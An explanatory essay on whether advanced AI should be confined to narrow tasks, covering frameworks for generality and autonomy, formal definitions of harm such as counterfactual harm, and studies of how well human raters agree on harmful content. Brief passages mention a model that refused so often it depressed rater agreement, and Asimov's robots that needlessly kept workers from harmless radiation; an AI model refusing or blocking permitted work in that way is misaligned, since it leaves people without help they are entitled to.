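# Should advanced AI be limited in scope? The argument that narrow systems are safer than general ones

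## What does it mean to limit the scope of an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ greatly in how much they can do. Some perform a single task, such as playing chess or marking possible tumours on an X-ray, while others write software, translate, answer medical questions and operate a computer. Some researchers and campaigners want developers to keep AI systems and robots to limited tasks, arguing that neither people nor machines judge harm reliably and that a system that can do less is easier to control. Critics reply that a narrow system can also do great harm, that limits would sacrifice too much or would not hold, or that breadth is the wrong thing to limit.

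Much of this dispute depends on what "limited" means. A system's scope is the set of tasks, settings and actions that it is able or allowed to take on. The definition covers both ability and permission because a system can often do things that its operator does not allow.

### Narrow and general systems

A narrow, or task-specific, AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks and is competent only at those. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It could find winning moves, but it could not steer a car to the store and buy milk, as the If Anyone Builds It page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* observes. A general-purpose system can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Chatbots are the familiar example. They run on language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text by predicting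 what comes next. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that predicting text well takes so many different skills that the resulting system is surprisingly general, even though prediction might be called a single task.

Aguirre also ties the distinction to predictability. A strong chess program may play a move that no one foresaw, but it will only ever play chess, so people can predict the range and type of its behaviour even when they can't predict its results. With a general-purpose system, all three are uncertain, because training can produce abilities that the developers did not intend or expect. This difference directly affects controllability, or how reliably people can predict, direct, correct and stop a system.

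Generality comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that runs from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. They rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, G.1 because it masters one game and cannot transfer that skill even to a closely related one. They rate a Waymo driverless car G.2 because it handles the related tasks that make up driving, and the 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 G.3 because it works across several quite different domains.

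Researchers do not always agree on where a system belongs on such a scale. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow, as do Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because it handles diverse classes of molecules and researchers can adapt such models to other jobs, such as designing small ring-shaped proteins. The change of version explains some of this disagreement. The rest depends on how finely one counts tasks, since a layman would see "predicting molecular structure" as one task and a biochemist might see a dozen. Morris and colleagues concede that they have no agreed list of tasks for measuring generality, and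 no agreed share of such a list that a system must master.

"Levels of AGI" rates AI systems separately on breadth and on performance, meaning how well a system does the tasks it takes on. It classes AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as general but, at most tasks, only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A demand for "less powerful AI" could therefore mean a demand for narrower systems or for systems that perform less well.

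### Three properties

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving its steps. Aguirre's account of AI risk combines autonomy with generality and what he calls intelligence (capability, or competence at cognitive tasks), and he gives a rough test for each. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It is strongly general if it performs tasks nobody deliberately trained it for and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is also general, across a broad range of tasks.

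Five familiar kinds of system come out roughly like this:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low: a scientist asks and it answers | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High, within one garden | Low | Low: the job takes little thought |
| Driverless car | High | Low: driving only | High at driving |
| Chatbot of 2023 (GPT-4) | Low | High | Middling |
| Software agent of late 2026 | High | High | High, though uneven |

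The entries for GPT-4 are Aguirre's own judgements, as are AlphaFold's high capability and low generality. He also names autonomous vehicles and robots as strongly autonomous, and the mower barely qualifies as one of them. Aguirre does not rate a driverless car's capability, but Morris and colleagues expected a car that could drive itself anywhere to reach one of their top two levels of narrow performance.

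The agent in the last row is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions. Developers usually make one by giving a language model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run programs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable* product page, the company's Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, can work as an agent for days at a time, planning in stages, delegating to sub-agents and checking its own work. In November, Anthropic's engineers asked Fable 5.2, two versions later, for a prototype operating system. According to Yu Yang (余杨, 2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, the model started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop.

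Aguirre takes AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", to mean "autonomous general intelligence", and reserves the term for systems that are high in all three properties. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, also combines independence, performance and breadth in its definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether any system has reached that point is a matter of opinion. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", where "jagged" means that a system excels at some hard tasks and fails at some easier ones. Superintelligence, a further step, is AI that far exceeds the best people across most kinds of mental work. Aguirre worries that both could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct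 or stop an AI system.

Aguirre uses "tool AI" for systems that don't combine all three of autonomy, generality and high capability. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, the least troublesome tools have just one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is capable. Tools with two are more useful and riskier. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. The phrase also has an older meaning. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a passage in which the example of a tool is Google Maps, which generates information and leaves the user to act on it or ignore it. The auction bot is a tool in Aguirre's sense but not in the older one, because it places bids itself.

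Aguirre's diagram is useful mainly because it separates breadth, independence and competence, but it omits how much a system can affect the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel capture this with a further dimension, efficacy, which measures how much a system can alter its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. They give AlphaGo the same autonomy rating as a tool-using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. Both can act at length without direct supervision, but AlphaGo can change only the state of a Go board, while Claude can operate software that other people depend on. A driverless car has high efficacy because a collision can't be undone. Two systems at the same position in Aguirre's diagram may therefore call for very different amounts of care, depending on what each is connected to.

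### Four ways to limit scope

People can limit an AI system's scope at several points, from training to use. Suppose a hospital wants AI to help find lung cancer.

A supplier can start limiting an AI system's scope in training, which determines what the system can do. It could train a model from nothing on chest scans that doctors have already labelled. That model will never draft a letter or plan a course of treatment, because nothing in its training would teach it to. Alternatively, the supplier could fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a large collection of radiological images. Both products might read scans equally well, and the supplier might describe both as specialised. But fine-tuning makes a model better in one field without necessarily removing its other abilities, so the second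 product may still be a general system.

Permissions govern what the system may do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that directly administers treatment through connected devices. Both could use the same model. This is why Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, the trained network, from a system, which is the model together with its interface, filters, tools and connections. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A biomedical laboratory that gains access to Mythos therefore gets a system with a wider scope, though the underlying model is unchanged.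 Autonomy is often a permission too. Morris and colleagues treat it as something designers and users choose, and stress that the right level need not be the highest the model is capable of.

The hospital also decides where the system works. It could run the software only on archived scans, where a mistake hurts nobody. It could place it in the radiology department, where a doctor reads each result before anything happens to a patient. Or it could connect the system to an infusion pump. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these kinds of environment simulated, mediated and physical. The environment matters enough in their ratings that an agent with only a few weak actions in a physical environment gets the same efficacy score as one with substantial powers that must work through human intermediaries. The hospital might narrow the setting further by using the system only for adult patients, or only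 with the type of scanner that produced the training images.

Finally, the law can restrict what a company may sell a system for and what a buyer may use it for. A regulator might approve the cancer detector only for flagging suspicious chest scans. A doctor who used it to set chemotherapy doses would break the rules, even if the system was good at it. Legislators can write such limits sector by sector, or they can impose duties based on the properties of the system itself, as Aguirre proposes.

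A system can be limited in some of these ways and not others, and arguments about "narrow AI" often overlook this. A general-purpose model that reads scans under a doctor's supervision, and is approved only for that use, is narrow in its permissions, setting and legal use but broad in its abilities. This may satisfy someone who worries about clumsy use of AI in medicine, but not someone who worries about what the model could do if it were stolen or if the hospital later gave it more tools. Three of the four limits depend on the arrangements around the model and may not hold when those change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly observe that new tools or a new deployment can considerably change what kind of agent a system is, even when the base model stays the same.

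### The starting point in late 2026

A limit on breadth would once have matched what developers already did. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), which discusses the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, noted that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs and saw no reason for anyone to write a single AI that did both jobs. It thought this would probably remain true of superintelligent systems. Developers have since built more general systems. Anthropic credits its latest general model with designing three working electronic devices, solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, and, in 30 hours, putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Narrow systems remain common, and some are superhuman at their tasks. But the strongest systems are general, and companies increasingly sell them as agents that need little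 supervision, so a rule confining advanced AI to limited tasks would now require developers to change course.

Opinion on whether to make that change divides into five main positions.

- Aguirre would ban the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high capability, while allowing systems that have only one or two of these.
- Drexler's proposal, and the domain-specific position generally, prefers many separate services, each of which works in its own field, to one agent that works in all of them.
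- Others would keep systems general but limit how far they act alone, in line with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its abilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited.
- Another group would regulate particular uses of AI, whatever the breadth of the system behind them, and build up society's resilience to the failures and misuse that get through.
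- The leading AI companies, for the most part, intend to build general systems and align them, which means making them reliably do what people want.

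## Can harm be defined precisely enough for a machine to avoid it?

Some supporters of limiting AI's scope argue that machines cannot reliably tell which actions would hurt people. An exact definition of harm would weaken that argument, because a machine could then check each planned action against it, however broad its job. Writers and researchers have looked for such a rule since the 1940s.

The best-known attempt comes from fiction. In 1940 the writer Isaac Asimov and the editor John W. Campbell drew up three Laws of Robotics. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three appeared in "Runaround" in March 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to ...". The other two require a robot to obey orders and protect itself, unless this would conflict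 with the First Law.

Many of Asimov's plots depend on ambiguities in the First Law. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as tests of an engineering design. A mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people what they want to hear. Another knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor, having judged this the lesser harm. In a third story, robots keep pulling workers away from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation, until officials obtain robots without the clause against allowing harm through inaction. That change made the robots dangerous, because one could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall. Clarke also asks how a robot should compare a likely small injury to one person with an unlikely grave one to another, and finds the stories inconsistent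 on this.

### Weld and Etzioni's planner

Two computer scientists at the University of Washington later treated the First Law as a research problem. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, posed four questions:

- How should one formalise the notion of harm?
- How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an unmanageable amount of computation?
- What should it do when its goals conflict with the need to avoid harm?
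- When should it prevent a person from harming herself?

They had ordinary accidents in mind. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A program told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

Their technical answer was to let people write down conditions the agent must respect. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that no action may make false, for example that every file either exists or has a copy on tape. If the condition is already false when the agent starts, the agent need not fix it. A "restore" constraint is weaker: the agent may break it during the job, say by uncompressing some files, but should put things back by the end. To handle conflicting goals, they ranked dont-disturb constraints above a person's orders, and orders above restore constraints.

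The agent's planner builds a plan one action at a time and tests each new action's effects against every constraint, which takes little computation. If an effect would violate a constraint, the planner has four possible responses. It can "disavow" the problem if the effect was already true at the start, since the action then does no new damage. If the effect occurs only under certain circumstances, it can "confront" the problem by making sure those circumstances don't arise. It can "evade" the problem by changing something else. Otherwise it must "refuse" the action and look for another way to reach its goal. Suppose the planner is trying to free up space and the action would delete a research paper that has no copy on tape. The paper exists and deletion always removes it, so the first two responses don't apply, and the planner must either copy the paper to tape or refuse to delete it.

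Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that their planner assumes the agent has complete and correct information about the starting situation, that nothing but the agent changes the world, and that every action has fully predictable effects. None of these assumptions is true of a busy highway. They also noted that the constraints can't express how much of a resource an agent may reasonably use up. They considered applying the constraints to human actions as well, to prevent people from harming themselves, but expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent that doesn't know what others are trying to do might tidy up while they are still working. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work.

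A larger gap is that the formalism doesn't include harm, so someone has to foresee that losing an uncopied file would be bad and write a constraint against it. This is manageable for a program that looks after a disk but much harder for a system that might take on almost any task. Etzioni later proposed new rules that avoid this problem. The first, according to Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 Laws of AI Updated*, is that an AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator. This rule relies on existing law and doesn't define harm.

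### Harm as a comparison

Most philosophers who try to define harm start from a comparison. Under the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) compares how well off the person actually is with how well off they are in the most similar possible world where the event does not happen. The account concerns harm on the whole, so a painful operation that saves someone's life does not count as a harm.

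Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula for use in machine learning. Suppose an agent takes action a, with outcome y. Let U be a utility function, which assigns a number to how good an outcome is for the person affected, and choose a default action for comparison, such as giving no treatment. In a simplified notation, the harm is then

h(a, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, y) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y))

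Here y′ is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P(y′ | a, y) is the probability that it would have done so, given what actually happened. The formula averages how much better each such outcome would have been than the actual one. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero, so they don't offset the better ones. Reversing the subtraction gives a measure of benefit.

The comparison matters, for example, when choosing between two treatments for a dangerous disease. Of 100 patients, 50 would recover untreated and 50 would die. Treatment A cures 30 of those who would have died and hurts nobody. Treatment B cures 40 of them but kills 10 patients who would have recovered.

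| What happens to the patient | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recovers, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments leave 80 patients well. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, A does 30 units of good and no harm, while B does 40 units of good and 10 of harm. The net gain is 30 either way, so an agent that only maximises recoveries has no reason to prefer A.

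Nobody could discover the difference from recovery rates either. In a perfect trial with 100 patients in each group, doctors would count 50 recoveries without treatment, 80 with A and 80 with B. Each row of the table combines what happened to a patient with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe both for the same person. A larger trial would only measure the same rates more accurately. Richens and colleagues give an upper limit that can be calculated from these rates: the share of patients harmed cannot exceed either the share who recover untreated or the share who die when treated. A and B could therefore each harm anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100. Narrowing that range requires some knowledge of how the treatments work, for instance that A does nothing when it fails.

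Their own example has the same totals but a different mechanism. Half of all patients would survive untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The allergy is equally common among patients who would have survived untreated and those who would not, so 10 of the 20 patients in every 100 whom treatment 2 kills would otherwise have lived. With either treatment 80 in 100 recover, but the measured harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 10 for treatment 2. The other 10 deaths under treatment 2 do not count as harm because the disease would have killed those patients anyway.

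Richens and colleagues assert, without citing evidence, that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. A patient who cares only about surviving and doesn't know whether they are allergic has no reason to prefer it, because either treatment gives them an 80% chance. The case for treatment 1 therefore depends on the view that a death the doctor causes is worse than a death the doctor fails to prevent. Many people hold that view, and a designer can decide how much weight to give it by setting λ, the agent's "harm aversion". The agent maximises utility minus λ times harm. Both treatments score 80 when λ is 0, but treatment 2 falls to 70 when λ is 1.

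### What Richens and colleagues proved

Designers might hope to get the same caution more simply by penalising risk or training a system on human feedback. Richens and colleagues call such an objective factual if an agent can score it from the circumstances, the action taken and the outcome, without considering what would otherwise have happened. Standard machine learning uses factual objectives.

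An example with an imaginary assistant shows the problem with penalising risk. The assistant manages an $80 investment for a woman called Alice, whose expected return is $100, with wide variation. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An agent that maximises expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An agent that penalises variation never chooses the free $10, and if it is cautious enough it cancels the investment, because it tries to reduce market swings even though it did not cause them. A sufficiently harm-averse agent takes the $10.

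Their main theorem generalises this. An action is "strictly harmful" if some other action would give the person at least as much utility and cause less harm. They prove that for every factual objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that maximising the objective can mean choosing a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem requires only a default action and two others, none of which is so good that its worst result beats another's best.

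The proof constructs two worlds with identical statistics, including recovery rates, but the first of two treatments harms more people than the second in one world and fewer in the other. Any score based on actions and outcomes is the same in both worlds, so an agent that follows it will choose wrongly in at least one. Human feedback can't remove the problem. Doctors could teach a system to treat deaths after treatment B as especially bad, which would work while B was the more harmful drug. But if the drugs' effects on individual patients were swapped while the totals stayed the same, the system would still avoid B, even though the other drug was now more harmful. By contrast, an agent that subtracts harm from utility is not strictly harmful in any world, provided that it calculates the harm correctly.

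The theorem shows that a damaging change always exists, but not how likely one is. It also assumes the counterfactual account of harm, so anyone who rejects that account need not accept the conclusion. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse agents would still make mistakes if their model of the world was wrong.

In a more realistic test, they used a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from randomised trials, and measured harm against a dose of zero. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by 2%. With λ set at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. So the method can change a practical decision, at least for a single drug whose effects researchers have already modelled.

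### Hard cases for the comparison

Treatment 2 kills 10 patients who would have died anyway. This is an example of a well-known problem called preemption, in which one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him otherwise, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which hardly anyone would accept.

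Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by letting the user of the formula ignore some of an action's effects. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. The user ignores Alice's effect on Eve and asks what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs and Eve had still stolen nothing. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. But Richens and colleagues don't think such effects should always be ignored. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice hasn't harmed him. Yet a thief who takes $1 from Bob, and so prevents a better thief from taking $2, has harmed him, and the causal diagram is the same in both cases. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm, direct and total, and that people must decide which one they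 are asking about. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller considerable freedom to tailor the result.

Omission raises a different problem. Bradley imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him, when Batman merely failed to benefit him. Hanna accepts this implication, at least where Batman would otherwise have handed the clubs over. If the Joker harmed Robin by changing Batman's mind, then Batman's change of mind harmed Robin too, though only a little. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they more readily call an act harmful when they think it is wrong.

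Richens and colleagues prefer to adjust the baseline. If Alice owes Bob nothing, the natural baseline is that she keeps her golf clubs, so keeping them does no harm. If she works in a shop where Bob has already paid for a set, the natural baseline is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, a doctor who should have treated a dying patient and didn't has done harm, while a passer-by with no duty of care has not. These verdicts are plausible, but in each example the baseline depends on what someone was obliged to do, so choosing it requires the moral judgement that Hanna wanted to keep out of the definition.

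Philosophers also disagree about whether to define harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, describes two other accounts. A historical account compares a person's condition with how it was before. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's account makes no comparison and treats harm as a condition seriously at odds with the person's will. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* keeps the counterfactual comparison but gives priority to the alternatives that are relevant in the situation, so someone must decide which those are.

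A newer objection is that there may not always be a fact about what would have happened. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve real chance, the standard way of understanding claims about what would have happened leaves the value of any event indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. A July announcement from the London School of Economics, *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), describes a broader objection by Adam Wingårdh, who argues that in most standard cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. Richens and colleagues' formula doesn't resolve this problem, because it rests on the assumption that hidden factors, such as an allergy, fix how each patient would respond to each treatment, and its probabilities express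 ignorance of those factors.

### The car that swerves into a fence

Beckers and colleagues broaden the definition's account of causation, so that an event can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. They also compare the outcome with a default utility, a level of wellbeing that serves as the standard for the situation. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They test for causation by imagining the alternative while holding some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

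The default utility determines when failing to do something for a person counts as harm. Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so going without them does not put him below the default. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season, the default would be higher and failing to buy them would harm Robin. For the same reason, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

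Beckers and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will crash in 8 seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so it swerves into the safety fence and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, both drivers would have been hurt much more severely. They give Bob a utility of 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. The default utility is 1.

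Bob's car swerved and never hit the other one. If we hold fixed the fact that the cars didn't collide and remove the swerve, Bob is uninjured, so the swerve caused his injury and the car harmed him. But in reality he would have fared worse without the swerve. Beckers and colleagues therefore distinguish harm from strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. By that test the car did Bob no strict harm, and the manufacturer can argue that the car was justified.

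Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered into the oncoming lane and back. If the model includes an alert as a third option and Bob is right that he could have done this, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, but they use their model to show that it is about which options the car had. That is useful to a court, but it also means a manufacturer could improve its position by leaving options out of the design and then out of the model.

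The two teams have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine, which causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction in the patient. If the standard medicine is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm, since an action can't be worse than itself. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, and that the sensible one here is no treatment. Their own counterexample is an officer who lets a soldier drown while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed him.

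They also disagree about medicine. Treatment A leaves 20 patients dead, all of whom would have died untreated. Treatment B fails to save only 10 of the 50 patients whom the disease would kill, so at least 10 of the 20 who died on A would have lived on B. If B is among the alternatives and survival is the default, A harmed those patients under Beckers and colleagues' definition, even though it left nobody worse off than no treatment. Richens and colleagues consider this the wrong standard for judging a medicine, but allow that it might suit a doctor who could tell in advance which patients would respond to which drug.

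### What people must still supply

These formal definitions solve part of the problem. Given the necessary information, a machine can use them to calculate harm, distinguish treatment A from treatment B and trade harm against benefit at a rate its designers choose. Weld and Etzioni's planner could do none of this. But the necessary information includes a causal model, a measure of wellbeing and a baseline, which the definitions do not supply.

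Causal models are hard to obtain outside well-studied fields. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent knows how actions produce outcomes and that no hidden factor influences both. When the agent doesn't know, it can use an upper limit on harm like the one calculated from the trial, which is safe but may rule out good treatments along with bad ones. They also point to machine-learning systems that estimate counterfactuals from medical images and other complicated data, though these estimates can be wrong. The definition from Beckers and colleagues is also hard to compute, because it requires searching through possible actions and combinations of fixed facts. They expect practical models to have few variables. Richens and colleagues reply that this method can't handle even their aripiprazole model, which has a continuous range of doses.

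Measuring wellbeing requires deciding whose judgement counts. Beckers and colleagues note that if a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might use the parent's idea of what is good for the child rather than the child's own. When an action affects many people, one must also decide how to combine their harms. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding them up, weighted by probability, is not always appropriate. People often disagree even about how harmful a single act is.

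Neither team has a general method for choosing the baseline. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour that a person would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened if a person had read the scan. The hospital claims that using the system is the best available policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Because they use different baselines, the family and the hospital could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient.

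All three inputs are easier to supply for a narrow task. The aripiprazole study had one drug, one score for symptoms and an obvious baseline of no drug. An assistant that managed a person's health, money and correspondence would need a causal model of all three areas, a common scale for weighing them, and a suitable default for each kind of decision. A care robot would face similar demands in a single home. Limiting a system's scope reduces the number of cases for which people have to specify these inputs in advance, though it does not make harm easier to define in general.

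## How far do people and machines agree about what is harmful?

AI developers have no complete definition of harm, so they rely on people to label requests and chatbot responses as harmful or safe. Developers use these labels to train chatbots, build filters that block dangerous material, and score new models. As Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, this practice assumes that people's judgements, suitably combined, are a valid guide to what a system should do. If raters often disagree, it is unclear what the system is learning.

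### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases that two raters label the same way overstates their agreement when harm is rare, because they can match on most cases by chance. Suppose each rater picks 10 of every 100 responses at random and marks them as harmful. Both will call a response harmful 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and safe 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they will agree on about 82% of responses.

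A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) gives the standard formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two invented examples with 100 responses each show how correcting for chance agreement changes the result.

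| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater marks as harmful | 10 | 50 |
| Both say "harmful" | 5 | 45 |
| Both say "safe" | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In each example, the raters agree on 90 responses. But in the example where harm is rare, 15 responses are judged harmful by at least one rater, and only 5 by both.

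A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. By convention, researchers call 0.60 or more "substantial". Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but works with any number of raters, and it can treat a one-point difference on a five-point scale as less serious than a four-point difference.

Real labels show the same effect. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 items and agreed on 92.6% of them, but kappa was only 0.66. One marked 161 items as harmful and the other 103, and at those rates they would agree on about 78% of items by chance.

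### Where people agree and where they don't

People agree closely when the cases are clear and the question is specific. For *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people used a written rubric to label 185 chatbot responses to harmful requests. They agreed on 182 of the 183 responses that both felt able to classify as unsafe or not (kappa 0.96). In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 17 trained raters score 2,904 responses on a five-point scale that described each point in words, and alpha was about 0.80. The wide range of responses, from plain refusals to seriously harmful answers, probably raised agreement. Agreement was lower on responses from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Van Doren and Ford suspect was because the model refused so often. When nearly every response deserves the lowest score, alpha can be low even if raters seldom disagree.

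Agreement falls when researchers select hard cases. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) chose prompts for AIMS, the dataset described in *Paved with True Intents*, by running an automatic classifier over a large collection and keeping those it gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Their raters wrote down what they thought the user wanted and placed each prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. After the researchers reduced these ratings to safe or harmful, kappa was 0.55 on the prompts that more than one person had rated. The new labels matched the original collection's labels for only 72% of prompts.

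Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) also concentrated on borderline cases in *PLURIHARMS*. They had a language model rewrite existing prompts at 11 levels of harmfulness and selected 150, almost two-thirds of them from the three middle levels. A hundred people in the United States then rated every prompt on a scale from 0 (such as a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (such as a question about how to traffic children). Ratings varied most for prompts at the middle-to-high levels. One was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, which a reader could interpret as research or as an attempt to find a method.

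Ratings depended much more on what a prompt asked about than on the rater's background. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Prompts about child harm, self-harm and crime tended to get higher ratings, and those about psychological and social harm lower ones. Li and colleagues take this to mean that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers. Raters' traits explained only 2% of the variation, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

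The AIMS and PluriHarms results therefore describe disagreement about borderline cases and are little guide to everyday requests, most of which are far from borderline. But the choice of cases doesn't explain all the disagreement in this research. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) put 175 prompts about disability to three language models: Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Almost half the prompts were ordinary questions that made no attempt to provoke a bad answer. Two of four raters with personal experience of disability labelled each of the 525 responses. The two agreed on 73% of them, but kappa averaged only 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, apparently depending on which two people were rating.

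Agreement varied widely by type of harm. It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant (kappa 0.18). This is unsurprising, because telling a blind cook to touch a hot pan is dangerous whoever reads the advice, while whether a sympathetic reply is pitying depends a good deal on the reader.

When the same four people rated the prompts instead of the responses, alpha was 0.63, and they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Each gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience. Among the responses on which both raters agreed, 17.5% were harmful. The headline figure for all responses was 23.6%, after a fifth person settled the 143 disputed cases.

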